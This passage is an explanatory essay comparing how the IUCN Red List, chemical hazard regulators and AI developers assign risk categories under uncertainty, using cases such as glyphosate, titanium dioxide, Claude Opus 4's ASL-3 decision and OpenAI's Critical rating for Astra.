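Criterion C has two routes, each with a different minimum standard of evidence for a decline. Suppose a careful survey estimates that 2,000 mature individuals of a parrot remain, and trade records suggest a 25 per cent decline in five years, which is longer than two generations for this parrot. Both numbers meet the Endangered thresholds for the first route, which requires a decline of at least 20 per cent. But the decline must be estimated, and trade records usually support only an inferred one, so the parrot does not qualify under this route. The second route accepts an inferred decline of any speed, and the parrot qualifies as Endangered under it if at least 95 per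 cent of the population lives in one subpopulation.

Evidence can move up the ranking when data replace assumptions. For example, falling catches may mean that fish are scarcer or that fewer boats went out. An assessor who knows how fishing effort, efficiency and location have changed can calculate the decline in the fish population and treat it as "estimated".

### Weighing studies of a chemical

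Studies of whether a chemical causes cancer or other health hazards often disagree. OSHA requires classifiers to consider positive and negative results together, along with the quality and consistency of the data. They may also use information about related chemicals and about how the substance acts in the body. If human and animal studies conflict, classifiers have to evaluate how reliable each is rather than count the studies on each side. If they doubt that an effect in animals applies to people, they may choose a lower category.

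Under OSHA's general principles for health hazards, one sound positive study may be enough to classify a chemical as hazardous. A negative study does not necessarily cancel it, because the negative study may be too small to detect a real effect. In a study of 1,000 workers that would normally find one case of a rare cancer, a chemical that doubles the risk would raise the expected number to two. But the researchers would find two or more cases about 26 per cent of the time even if the chemical were harmless. Failing to find an effect in such a study is therefore weak evidence against a clear result in animals.

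Treating any positive result as decisive would cause the opposite problem. If 20 independent teams tested a harmless chemical, and each had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64 per cent. OSHA therefore has good reason to require results that are biologically as well as statistically significant, and to have classifiers consider a positive study alongside the others.

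OSHA's rules have no setting like risk tolerance. They permit, but do not require, classification based on one good positive study, so two competent experts can read the same studies and choose different categories. Neither has to publish the other categories they thought plausible. The Red List method makes the assessor's attitude to risk visible, but it requires numerical estimates, and there is no obvious way to express a disagreement between a rat study and a study of factory workers as a plausible range.

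### Claude Opus 4 and the "zone of ambiguity"

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), without having established that the model needed them. The company's policy at the time required these safeguards for any model it had not found to be far enough below the threshold. ASL-3 mainly concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes automated filters for a narrow class of dangerous requests and answers, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights.

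Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes how the company chose a safety level for Claude Opus 4. One team tested several versions of the model from different points in training, including some without safety training, and another team criticised its report. To be conservative, Anthropic included every version's scores in its final report on the model's capabilities. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the final decision. They could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but they did rule out the next level, ASL-4. They kept the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

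In effect, Anthropic published a range of plausible tiers, ASL-2 to ASL-3, and chose the higher. This is close to what IUCN asks for, and it gives readers more information than most Red List categories or chemical labels do.

One test shows how wide the uncertainty was. *Claude 4*, a primer on the models, reports a trial in which people attempted a task related to acquiring biological weapons. The group without Opus 4 scored 25 per cent, plus or minus 13 points, and the group with it scored 63 per cent, plus or minus 13. The ratio of about 2.5 was below the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as the limit of acceptable risk, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3.

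If we treat those margins as plausible ranges, as a Red List assessor might, the lowest ratio is 50/38, or 1.3, and the highest is 76/12, or 6.3. A proper statistical interval would be narrower, because both groups are unlikely to be at their extremes at once, but the limit of 2.8 is well inside this range. Sonnet 4's ratio was 1.7, and with margins of the same size, its range would also extend past 2.8, to about 4.6. So this trial alone can't explain why Anthropic ruled out ASL-3 for one model and not the other, but the company also had other tests, on which Sonnet 4 improved less.

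The decision confused some readers, including a commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* who could not tell how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had. Both get the same safeguards and differ only in the evidence about whether they have reached ASL-3.

Anthropic called the measure provisional and said it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Nine months later, in February 2026, Anthropic was still unsure about the biological risks of its models and wrote of a "zone of ambiguity". The models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but these results didn't prove that the risk was high. A long trial in a real laboratory, which Anthropic had supported, also gave ambiguous results, and more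 powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

Some of this ambiguity comes from measurement error, which a larger trial could reduce. But no trial can settle how much help counts as significant, because the threshold doesn't specify an amount.

### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI resolved a similar doubt in less than four weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had rated its previous models no higher than High.

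Without waiting for a firm rating, OpenAI tightened security around Astra, began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also planned to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that it believed Astra met the Critical threshold. By then it had run new tests, including one built from recently disclosed software flaws because Astra might have seen older flaws in training. Experts had also assessed the model against well-protected software. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It released the model on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

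The 25 days between the two announcements mattered because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level. If the company had waited for firm evidence before treating the model as Critical, it would have spent those days developing a Critical model under rules meant for a less dangerous one.

The evidence was also easier to get than in biology, where Anthropic had to rely on safer substitutes for making a weapon, because testers can watch a model break into a protected test system.

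### How unlikely is "ruled out"?

In practice, "cannot rule out" must allow for some remaining doubt, because Anthropic did rule out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4, and a developer can hardly ever prove that a model lacks an ability. Taken literally, the phrase would resemble a risk tolerance of zero, which is more cautious than IUCN's risk tolerance of 0.40 to 0.49 and is the worst-case reasoning that IUCN warns against.

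Neither company's announcement gives a figure for how unlikely a danger must be to count as ruled out. Suppose testers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has crossed a threshold. A company that considers anything below 5 per cent ruled out would apply the stronger safeguards, and a company that draws the line at 20 per cent would not. Both could truthfully say that they apply the stronger safeguards whenever they can't rule out the danger. An outsider comparing their tiers would think the models differed, when the companies had only chosen different cutoffs.

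IUCN's risk tolerance of 0.45 is a setting in a calculation. It doesn't mean that a species must have a 45 per cent chance of being threatened. Its advantage is that another assessor who enters the same range and uses the same setting will get the same category. AI developers would find this harder, because many of their thresholds have no numerical scale on which to place a range.

IUCN also excludes the cost of protection when deciding how cautious to be, which is easier because its categories don't oblige anyone to act. An AI tier often determines the safeguards directly, so a developer's choice of how cautious to be also affects how much it spends and how long it delays.

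### Is precaution worth its cost?

The argument for precaution is strongest when a missed danger costs far more than a false alarm. If extra safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent an expected loss of $1 billion if the model had crossed the threshold, they are worth buying whenever the chance that it has is above 2 per cent. Waiting until the chance passed 50 per cent would make little financial sense. These figures are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain, but an evidentiary attitude makes sense only if a developer thinks the two costs are fairly similar.

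It is also easier to remove safeguards than to undo the effects of an attack. Anthropic adds that acting early let it develop and refine its protections before it was sure it needed them. Precaution also gives a company a reason to run better tests, because good evidence that a model is below the threshold could save it the cost of the safeguards. By contrast, under an evidentiary rule, a company that tests less is less likely to find anything that obliges it to act.

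A precautionary rule can produce many false alarms. If 100 models each had a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, treating them all as dangerous would be wrong for about 80 of them. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. A false alarm that interrupts this defensive work can leave people less safe.

Acting on uncertain evidence also makes it harder to persuade others to act. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to convince other companies and governments to take action. It found that it could apply safeguards to its own models while still uncertain, but that uncertain evidence was a weak argument for asking others to do the same. This was one of its reasons for rewriting the policy in 2026.

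## Do different assessors reach the same category, and is it right?

A rule for choosing a category should lead different assessors to the same answer, and that answer should be right. Assessors can agree on a wrong answer. If ten biologists rely on the same inflated count of a frog population, they may all choose Least Concern while the frog is dying out. Researchers have tested the Red List for both agreement and accuracy. For chemicals, there is plenty of evidence on how often companies disagree. For AI tiers, there is very little evidence on either agreement or accuracy.

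### The same information, different categories

In *The Consistency of Extinction Risk Classification Protocols*, Regan, Burgman and colleagues (2005) gave 18 assessors identical information about 13 species. The assessors used it to estimate the figures required by three systems: the Red List, NatureServe's ranking and one from Florida's wildlife agency. Any differences between assessors therefore came from how they interpreted the information.

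Under all three systems, several species ranged from low risk to high risk depending on the assessor. Assessors agreed best about which species belonged in the highest category (50 to 70 per cent), less well about the lowest (20 to 40 per cent), and poorly about the categories in between. Disagreement about the middle categories is a problem for the Red List because the line between threatened and not threatened runs through the middle of its scale.

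Numerical thresholds don't prevent this, because someone still has to estimate the number. If one assessor thinks a declining bird has 2,400 mature individuals and another thinks it has 2,600, their estimates fall on opposite sides of criterion C's threshold for Endangered, although they differ by only 8 per cent.

Regan and colleagues recommended peer review, consensus among several assessors, and caution about assessments made by one person. IUCN has expanded its guidelines and training since then, so agreement may have improved.

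### Testing the criteria on species that died out

To test accuracy, researchers need species whose fate they already know. Keith, McCarthy and colleagues (2004), in *Protocol for listing threatened species can forecast extinction*, chose 18 pairs of related bird and mammal species in which one had died out and the other had survived. Eight assessors classified them. According to Akçakaya and colleagues, the data came from before the extinctions and before any Red List existed, so no listing could have affected whether a species survived.

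Some assessors did much better than others. The results improved when Keith and colleagues accounted for uncertainty in the estimates and combined the assessors' answers into a consensus. The extinct species then ranked as more threatened than the survivor in 70 to 80 per cent of pairs, and as less threatened in 10 to 20 per cent.

That is about 13 or 14 pairs right and two to four wrong. If 13 out of 16 were right, for example, guessing would produce a result that good only about 1 per cent of the time. But 18 pairs are too few to measure the error rate precisely, and birds and mammals are better known than most other animals. The rules also did only about as well as the assessors' subjective judgement, though critics can check the rules more easily.

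A consensus can be more accurate than a single assessor. If seven assessors each had a 70 per cent chance of ranking a pair correctly, and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 87 per cent of the time. The gain is smaller in practice because real assessors share the same evidence and often the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

#### The passenger pigeon

The passenger pigeon was once the most abundant bird in North America, and the last one died in a Cincinnati zoo in 1914. Stanton (2014), in *Present-day risk assessment would have predicted the extinction of the passenger pigeon*, used a computer model to find out when assessors using the Red List criteria would have classified the species as threatened. Nobody knows exactly how fast the birds bred or how many were shot, so Stanton built 6,000 versions of the model with different assumptions and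 ran each one 1,000 times. In most versions the population never came close to extinction. Stanton took the 467 versions in which it fell to 1,000 females at least once, and applied criteria A, C and D to every year of every run, using only what an assessor could have known by that year.

The pigeon died out by the end of the simulation in 21,297 of those 467,000 runs. By 1855, ten years after commercial hunting began in the model, it met the criteria for a threatened category in more than 90 per cent of the runs in which it died out. On average, it then spent 43 years in a threatened category before dying out. It qualified almost entirely under criterion A, the rate of decline, because there were still far too many birds to meet the thresholds for a small population.

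The criteria also flagged about two-thirds of the runs in which the pigeon survived, or nearly 300,000 runs. They flagged about 20,000 runs that ended in extinction, so the pigeon died out in only about 6 per cent of the flagged runs. This is not an estimate of the Red List's real false-alarm rate, because Stanton chose assumptions to cover what was possible rather than what was likely. A threatened category also does not mean that extinction is likely, since criterion E's threshold for Vulnerable is only a 10 per cent chance of extinction within 100 years.

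The reconstruction also assumes accurate population counts, which nobody had in 1855. People at the time could still see enormous flocks.

#### Simulated climate change

Some researchers doubted that the criteria would give enough warning of a slow threat such as climate change. In *Warning times for species extinctions due to climate change*, Stanton, Shoemaker and colleagues (2014) simulated 100 years of warming for reptiles and amphibians that live only in small parts of the United States. In the runs that ended in extinction, the species had been in a threatened category for a median of 62 years, and for more than 20 years in 99 per cent of cases. But half of these runs ended within 20 years of the species becoming Critically Endangered, so conservationists who waited for that category would often have had little time to act.

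In *Detecting extinction risk from climate change by IUCN red list criteria*, Keith, Mahony and colleagues chose the hip-pocket frog of eastern Australia as a difficult case. The frog is short-lived, so criterion A measures its decline over a short period, and it was listed as Least Concern. In their model, the frog qualified as threatened 40 to 80 years before its predicted extinction, depending on how much data the assessor had.

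Simulations like these test the criteria but not the people applying them, because they use known population figures, which a real assessor would have to estimate. When Stanton, Shoemaker and colleagues allowed only one criterion at a time to imitate missing data, warning times were substantially shorter. IUCN has acknowledged that assessors need more guidance on climate change, especially where data are poor.

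Akçakaya and colleagues also cite fairly high agreement between the Red List and other methods, including fisheries assessments. But Regan and colleagues found that agreement between their three systems was unpredictable and varied a lot between assessors. Agreement between methods is weak evidence of accuracy, because two methods that use the same population estimate will share its errors.

### Why survival doesn't refute a warning

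Listing a species as threatened can lead people to protect it, and if it then survives, nobody can tell from its survival whether the warning was wrong. Experts have estimated that conservation work prevented 21 to 32 bird extinctions between 1993 and 2020, and anyone who judged the Red List only by which species died out would count those birds as false alarms.

Even without protection, one species' survival is little evidence that the warning about it was wrong. If 100 species each had a 10 per cent chance of dying out within a century, about 90 would survive, and all 100 warnings would have been correct. Missed dangers are easier to spot. If a species dies out soon after an assessor lists it as Least Concern, either the assessment was wrong or something changed very quickly.

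AI tiers have the same problem. If a company places a model in a high tier, adds safeguards, and no attack follows, the safeguards may have stopped attackers, the model may never have been able to help them, or nobody may have tried. Researchers also can't repeat the species-pair test for AI, because they have no set of models known to have caused the catastrophes that the tiers describe.

However, an AI tier mostly concerns what a model can do, and in cybersecurity, though not in biology, testers can check that directly by switching off the model's safeguards and letting it attack a test network. Conservationists would not remove a rare bird's protection to test whether it would die out.

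### When companies classify the same chemical differently

Poisons are classified by numerical thresholds and a standard measurement, but repeated tests still disagree. In 2022, the toxicologist Agnes Karmaus and her colleagues compared repeated rat tests of the same chemicals and found that they gave the same hazard category only about 60 per cent of the time. They estimated that a measured LD50 could be off by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. A result of 400 mg/kg could therefore reflect a true value anywhere from about 230 to 700 mg/kg, a range that crosses the line between Categories 3 and 4 at 300 mg/kg.

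Further differences arise when a substance has no harmonised classification and companies classify it themselves (self-classification). The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) explains that companies notify their classifications to a public inventory run by the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA).

*Classification and Labelling Inventory* (Atlason, 2013), an overview by an ECHA scientific officer, reports that by March 2013 the agency had received 5.8 million notifications for 122,000 substances, an average of about 48 each. About 25 per cent of the substances had more than one classification. Companies may not have independently agreed about the other 75 per cent, because some of those substances may have had only one notifier, and others may have had many who copied the same supplier.

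Some of the differences are legitimate. If one company's solvent contains 0.2 per cent benzene, a known carcinogen, and another's contains 0.05 per cent, only the first is above the usual EU limit of 0.1 per cent, so the two products have different hazards even though they share a name. In other cases companies have different data or disagree about what the data mean. Atlason adds that plain errors, such as missing labels and incorrect hazard statements, were common.

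Someone who looks up a substance can't easily tell which explanation applies. The Irish regulator, HSA, explains in *Notification to the C&L Inventory* that the inventory shows how many companies reported each classification. But Atlason notes that the public version omits the companies' names and the composition of their products. The German accident insurers' association, DGUV, warns in *Classification and Labelling Inventory (C&L)* that ECHA does not verify the entries. Choosing the most common classification doesn't solve the problem, because many companies can copy the same mistake.

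EU law requires companies that notify different classifications for the same substance to "make every effort to come to an agreed entry". In January 2013 ECHA opened an online discussion room for each substance, where the companies concerned could talk anonymously. Atlason expected the entries to converge on one or a few per substance. They don't seem to have converged, since DGUV describes most substances as now having numerous classifications. In 2024 the EU amended CLP so that a company must give a reason if its classification is less severe than the most severe one in the inventory, which will give readers a better chance of finding out why companies disagree.

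### How the EU imposes one classification

For some substances the EU settles the matter by law:

1. A national authority or a company proposes a harmonised classification. Since the 2024 amendment, the Commission can also start the process.
2. ECHA publishes the proposal and invites comments and data.
3. ECHA's Risk Assessment Committee, made up of scientists nominated by EU countries, reviews the evidence and gives an opinion.
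4. The Commission decides whether to put the classification into law.

Every supplier must then use the resulting classification, although companies still classify the substance themselves for any hazard the decision doesn't cover. ECHA (2025) lists handling these proposals as one of its main tasks under CLP.

This is slow and expensive, so the EU concentrates on pesticides and on the most serious hazards, such as cancer and reproductive harm. It has a little over 4,000 harmonised entries, a small fraction of the substances in the inventory.

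Harmonisation guarantees that suppliers use the same classification, but not that the classification is right. If the committee makes a mistake, every supplier repeats it until someone changes the entry or a court annuls it. Still, the committee is likely to do better than a typical company because it sees evidence from several sides, publishes its reasoning and doesn't sell the product.

### Glyphosate

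Expert panels can also disagree with each other. In March 2015 IARC put glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, in Group 2A, as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November the European Food Safety Authority concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to be a carcinogenic hazard. ECHA's committee decided in 2017, and again in 2022, that the evidence did not justify any carcinogen category.

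IARC and ECHA's committee both assess hazard, so the usual explanation, that IARC assesses hazard while regulators assess risk, can't account for their disagreement over glyphosate. It does explain why a joint panel of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency could conclude in 2016 that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer through people's diets.

One difference between the panels is that IARC assessed both glyphosate and the weedkillers that combine it with other ingredients, while ECHA's committee classified only glyphosate itself.

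They also had different rules of evidence. IARC uses only publicly available evidence, so that anyone can check it. EU bodies also used unpublished studies submitted by manufacturers. These were often the detailed animal experiments that regulators require, but the companies selling glyphosate had paid for them. Including such studies adds useful data but makes the conclusion harder for outsiders to check.

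The rest was judgement. In one experiment that both sides considered, these numbers of male mice developed kidney tumours:

| Glyphosate in the diet | Mice with tumours |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 49 |
| Low dose | 0 of 49 |
| Middle dose | 1 of 50 |
| High dose | 3 of 50 |

IARC's panel tested whether tumours became more common as the dose rose. If glyphosate had no effect, chance would produce a trend at least this strong only about 3 per cent of the time, which scientists usually call statistically significant. EU reviewers gave weight to the lack of a significant difference between the high-dose mice and the untreated ones, since chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 32 per cent of the time. They also noted that the highest dose was very high, nearly 5 grams per kilogram of body weight a day, and that other studies did not consistently show the same tumours.

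Both readings are defensible. If ECHA's committee had found the animal evidence sufficient, the criteria would have supported Category 1B, and EU law generally bars pesticides in that category. Instead, in 2023 the EU renewed its approval of glyphosate for ten years.

### Scoring the AI companies' frameworks

Each AI model has only one developer, so there is no inventory showing where several companies disagree about how to classify the same model. At OpenAI, for example, an internal advisory group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

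Outsiders can at least compare the written rules. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each framework between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion. A framework that never mentioned a practice got 0, and one that addressed it only partially got 25. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase like "we may consider". They then weighted the criteria by importance and combined them into four equally weighted parts:

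| Part of the framework | Median company | Best company | Best of every company combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

OpenAI scored 33 per cent overall, close behind Anthropic, and Cohere came last with 8 per cent. The last column shows what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion, which is triple the median score.

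The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods. But some gaps affect the tiers directly. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) quotes what companies agreed in Seoul in 2024: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." The vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found makes that assessment difficult.

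These scores measure what companies have written, not whether they put models in the right tier. A company could define a threshold clearly but set it far too high, or it could break its promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a report on its testing), although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. A company with careful internal practices and a short document might score badly.

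The scoring also involved judgement. One researcher first assessed each part and two others reviewed all the scores, so the results are closer to a reviewed opinion than to several independent ratings. All the researchers worked for SaferAI, a non-profit that had helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can see which judgements they disagree with.

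Other scorers have ranked the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, while a separate project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 and Google DeepMind 20. Part of the disagreement, as with glyphosate, came from assessing different things, because AI Lab Watch also considered factors outside the frameworks, such as safety research. The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's score, for example, is for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

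### Who checks an AI tier?

Some outsiders test the models themselves. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Astra and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. It concluded that this supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. An earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded on the same network.

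This is good evidence that the models are dangerous, but it doesn't test every part of OpenAI's threshold, which refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". The institute used one simulated network with no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The institute also knew OpenAI's rating when it published its conclusion, nearly three months after Astra's release. An outside check would matter more to the public if it found, before release, that a company had rated a model too low.

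Most outside testing still depends on the company's cooperation. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to use independent evaluators in many cases, but makes exceptions, for instance if a company cannot find qualified ones. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, under the first US state law of its kind. But an auditor who checks only that a company followed its own procedure could approve a tier that another expert would reject.

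No published study appears to have given several independent teams the same evidence about an AI model and compared the tiers they chose. The nearest equivalent is METR's review of Anthropic's automated-research threshold. Experts still disagreed after the review about whether the company had crossed the threshold, even though it includes a number, unlike most AI thresholds. Regan and colleagues' assessors disagreed most about species in the middle of the scale, and AI assessors will probably disagree most about models near a threshold, where the choice of tier most affects the safeguards.

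## When and why may a category change?

A category can go out of date even if every assessor accepts it. A species may recover, a survey may find animals that nobody knew about, the authority that wrote the rules may change them, or a court may overturn a chemical's classification. The new category alone doesn't show which of these happened, so IUCN has rules for how quickly assessors may change a category and how they must explain the change.

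### Up at once, down after five years

When a species meets the criteria for a higher category, IUCN wants assessors to move it there without delay. They may move it to a lower category only after it has gone at least five years without meeting any of the criteria for its current one.

The five-year wait stops a species near a threshold from switching back and forth between categories. Suppose yearly counts of a parrot are 240, 260, 245 and 270 mature birds, and the population then stays above 250, the upper limit for Endangered under criterion D. Without the wait, the parrot would leave Endangered in the second year, return in the third and leave again in the fourth. With the wait, it stays Endangered until the ninth year.

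The five-year wait before a species can move to a lower category begins on the date the species stopped qualifying for the higher one, which may be long before anyone reassesses it. If a fish stopped meeting the criteria for Endangered in 2018, an assessor can move it down immediately in 2025. But if the records are too poor to show when it stopped qualifying, the five years begin with the 2025 assessment, and the fish can't move down until 2030.

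Assessors can move a reintroduced species out of Extinct in the Wild only after five years or once the released animals have produced viable offspring, whichever takes longer. They can correct a mistaken listing immediately, but they must recheck the species against all the criteria, because another criterion might still keep it in the higher category.

Under the rule, the list can overstate the risk to a recovering species for several years. That is usually better than moving the species to a lower category too early, since it might then lose protection and decline again before the next assessment.

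### Did the species change, or did the data?

Assessors must record one of these reasons for every change of category:

| Reason | What happened |
|---|---|
| Genuine (recent) | The species' status changed after the previous assessment |
| Genuine (since first assessment) | Its status changed earlier, but assessors have only now detected it |
| New information | Better data on numbers, range or rate of decline |
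| Taxonomy | Biologists split a species, merged it with another or stopped recognising it |
| Criteria revision | IUCN changed the criteria |
| Misinterpretation | The previous assessor misunderstood the criteria |
| Incorrect data | The previous assessor used the wrong data, for instance on another species |
| Other | For example, a new attitude to risk or a change in the guidelines |

Only changes made for the top two reasons count as genuine. For example, the Montserrat oriole went from Near Threatened in 1994 to Critically Endangered in 2000 because volcanic eruptions had destroyed two-thirds of its remaining habitat.

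Often a population grows while biologists also discover more of it. Assessors may not record both reasons, so they have to work out whether the real change was enough to cross the threshold. IUCN illustrates this with two species that both go from an estimated 150 individuals to 400, and so from Endangered to Vulnerable:

| | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 150 | 150 |
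| Growth of the known population | 200 | 50 |
| Newly discovered, stable population | 50 | 200 |
| New estimate | 400 | 400 |
| Actual number at the earlier assessment | 200 (Endangered) | 350 (Vulnerable) |
| Reason recorded | Genuine (recent) | New information |

Species A really was Endangered and has recovered. Species B should have been listed as Vulnerable all along.

IUCN's explanations of this test can conflict in other cases. Suppose the known population grew from 150 to 280, and biologists also found 120 individuals that had always been there. The growth alone crosses the threshold of 250, which suggests a genuine change. But including the newly found individuals, the earlier total was 270, so the species already belonged in Vulnerable. Treating the change as non-genuine makes more sense for measuring trends, because the species would have been in the same category both times.

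Sometimes the assessor also has to work out when a change happened. The Ethiopian bush-crow moved from Vulnerable to Endangered in 2005, but IUCN dated the change to between 1994 and 2000. Observers' encounters with the bird had fallen by 80 per cent between 1989 and 2003. At a constant rate, the decline would have passed 50 per cent, the threshold for Endangered, in about 1995.

### Why the reasons matter for measuring trends

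Governments use the Red List Index to track whether groups of species are moving towards extinction. To calculate it, researchers give each species a score from 0 for Least Concern to 5 for Extinct, with Near Threatened, Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered in between. They add up the scores, divide the sum by the highest possible sum, and subtract the result from 1. The index is 1 if every species is Least Concern and 0 if all are extinct.

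Suppose that in a group of 100 species, 70 are Least Concern and 10 each are Near Threatened, Vulnerable and Endangered. Their scores add up to 60 out of a possible 500, so the index is 0.88. Later, surveys show that five of the Endangered species had been common all along, and assessors move them to Least Concern. Over the same period, five other species really decline, from Least Concern to Vulnerable. The total score falls to 55, and the index rises to 0.89.

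| | Earlier index | Later index | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the categories as published | 0.88 | 0.89 | Slight improvement |
| After correcting the earlier categories | 0.91 | 0.89 | Decline |

Five species in the group have declined and none has recovered, but the published categories make it look as if the group has improved. Because assessors record why categories change, researchers can correct the earlier categories and find the real trend.

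### The green turtle

In October 2025 IUCN moved the green turtle from Endangered to Least Concern, skipping two categories. IUCN reports that the global population has grown by about 28 per cent since the 1970s. It credits conservation work such as protecting nesting females and their eggs, limiting trade, and fitting fishing nets with devices that let turtles escape.

Green turtles are still much rarer than they were before European colonisation and large-scale hunting. A species can be badly depleted and still be Least Concern, because criterion A covers only the last three generations. If a population fell from 100,000 to 40,000 before that period and then grew by 28 per cent, to about 51,000, the assessor would record an increase even though the population was about half its original size.

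A global category can also hide local problems. Raine Island in Australia is the world's largest green turtle nesting site, and the number of hatchlings produced in that region has been falling for several years. IUCN lets assessors list such a subpopulation separately, but most news coverage was about the species as a whole.

Some conservationists object to this kind of good news because governments may take it as a reason to stop protecting the species. The worry is reasonable for the turtle, since its recovery depended on limiting hunting and accidental catch, and both continue. Akçakaya and colleagues point to the separate Green Status assessment, which would still count a Least Concern species as depleted if it had disappeared from much of its former range.

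That helps only if funders and governments look at both assessments. Still, keeping a recovered species in Endangered would also do damage, because people would have less reason to trust the category and conservationists would lose some of their best evidence that protection works. The five-year rule at least prevents a move to a lower category after only one or two good years.

### Fixed criteria, changing guidance

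IUCN has not changed the criteria since 2001 because changes make categories harder to compare over time. When it raised the lowest threshold under criterion A from 20 to 30 per cent, a species with a 25 per cent decline could drop out of Vulnerable even though its population had not grown. Another change would also affect the more than 100 countries that have published national lists, many of which are based on IUCN's criteria.

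The guidelines can change more often because they mostly cover methods. IUCN has used them to explain how to draw the boundary around a species' range (2006), how to infer an extinction from threats and search records (2019), and how to use climate models (2010 and 2024).

Such guidance can still change a species' category. The plant described earlier, with 150 scattered sites, would go from Endangered to Vulnerable if an assessor switched from a 1 km grid to the 2 km grid that IUCN now recommends. The assessor would record the reason as "Other", so the new category wouldn't appear as a recovery in the Red List Index.

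Akçakaya and colleagues would require evidence that a new criterion or threshold predicts extinction. It would also have to be practical for many kinds of organism, and make assessments more certain or move some species into a higher category. Because assessors use the highest category a species reaches, a new criterion can only move species up, and one that never did so would usually add nothing.

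A useful new criterion has to move some species into a higher category, but the overall level of risk that each category represents has to stay about the same. If the criterion moved thousands of species up, "Endangered" would no longer mean what it did before.

Some biologists have proposed criteria based on genetic diversity. Akçakaya and colleagues agree that losing genetic diversity can increase extinction risk, but argue that the effects mostly appear in things the existing criteria cover, such as population size. Assessors can also include genetics in the population models used for criterion E. Anyone who wants a separate genetic criterion would have to show that it identifies endangered species that the existing ones miss.

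IUCN is working on a quicker procedure for smaller changes, such as counting species that are Extinct in the Wild as "threatened".

### Titanium dioxide: nine years from proposal to annulment

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, plastics and sunscreen. In 2016 France proposed that the EU classify it as a Category 1B carcinogen when inhaled. ECHA's Risk Assessment Committee decided in 2017 that the evidence supported only Category 2, for suspected carcinogens. The European Commission put the Category 2 classification into law, and from October 2021 it applied to powders made up of at least 1 per cent particles no more than 10 micrometres across.

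The case depended heavily on a 1995 experiment in which rats that breathed large amounts of titanium dioxide developed lung tumours. Cells in the lungs normally clear away dust, but a high enough dose overwhelms them. If the rats' lungs were badly overloaded, that might explain the tumours, and the experiment might not show whether titanium dioxide causes cancer at lower doses.

To judge the overload, the committee estimated how much space the particles took up in the lungs. It used the density of single particles, but titanium dioxide particles form clumps with gaps between them. If a clump were half empty space, the same weight would take up twice the volume. The committee may therefore have underestimated the overload.

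Companies that made or used the pigment challenged the classification in court, and in November 2022 the EU's General Court annulled it, partly because of this calculation. The court also held that EU law allows such a classification only if causing cancer is an intrinsic property of the substance. In its view, the danger here came from large amounts of small particles building up in the lungs.

France and the Commission appealed, and the classification stayed in force during the appeal. On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment. It thought the General Court had gone too far into the science, but agreed that the committee had not considered everything relevant to the calculation. That was enough to decide the case, so the court did not settle what counts as an intrinsic property.

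Suppliers stopped using the classification after almost four years. In Red List terms, this was a non-genuine change, because nothing about titanium dioxide itself had changed. The court had not found it safe. Suppliers still have to judge for themselves whether their powders are hazardous, and IARC still lists titanium dioxide in Group 2B, as a possible carcinogen.

### How quickly must a chemical's label change?

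EU companies must review their own classifications when they learn of relevant new evidence. If they have evidence against a harmonised classification, they must take it to a national authority.

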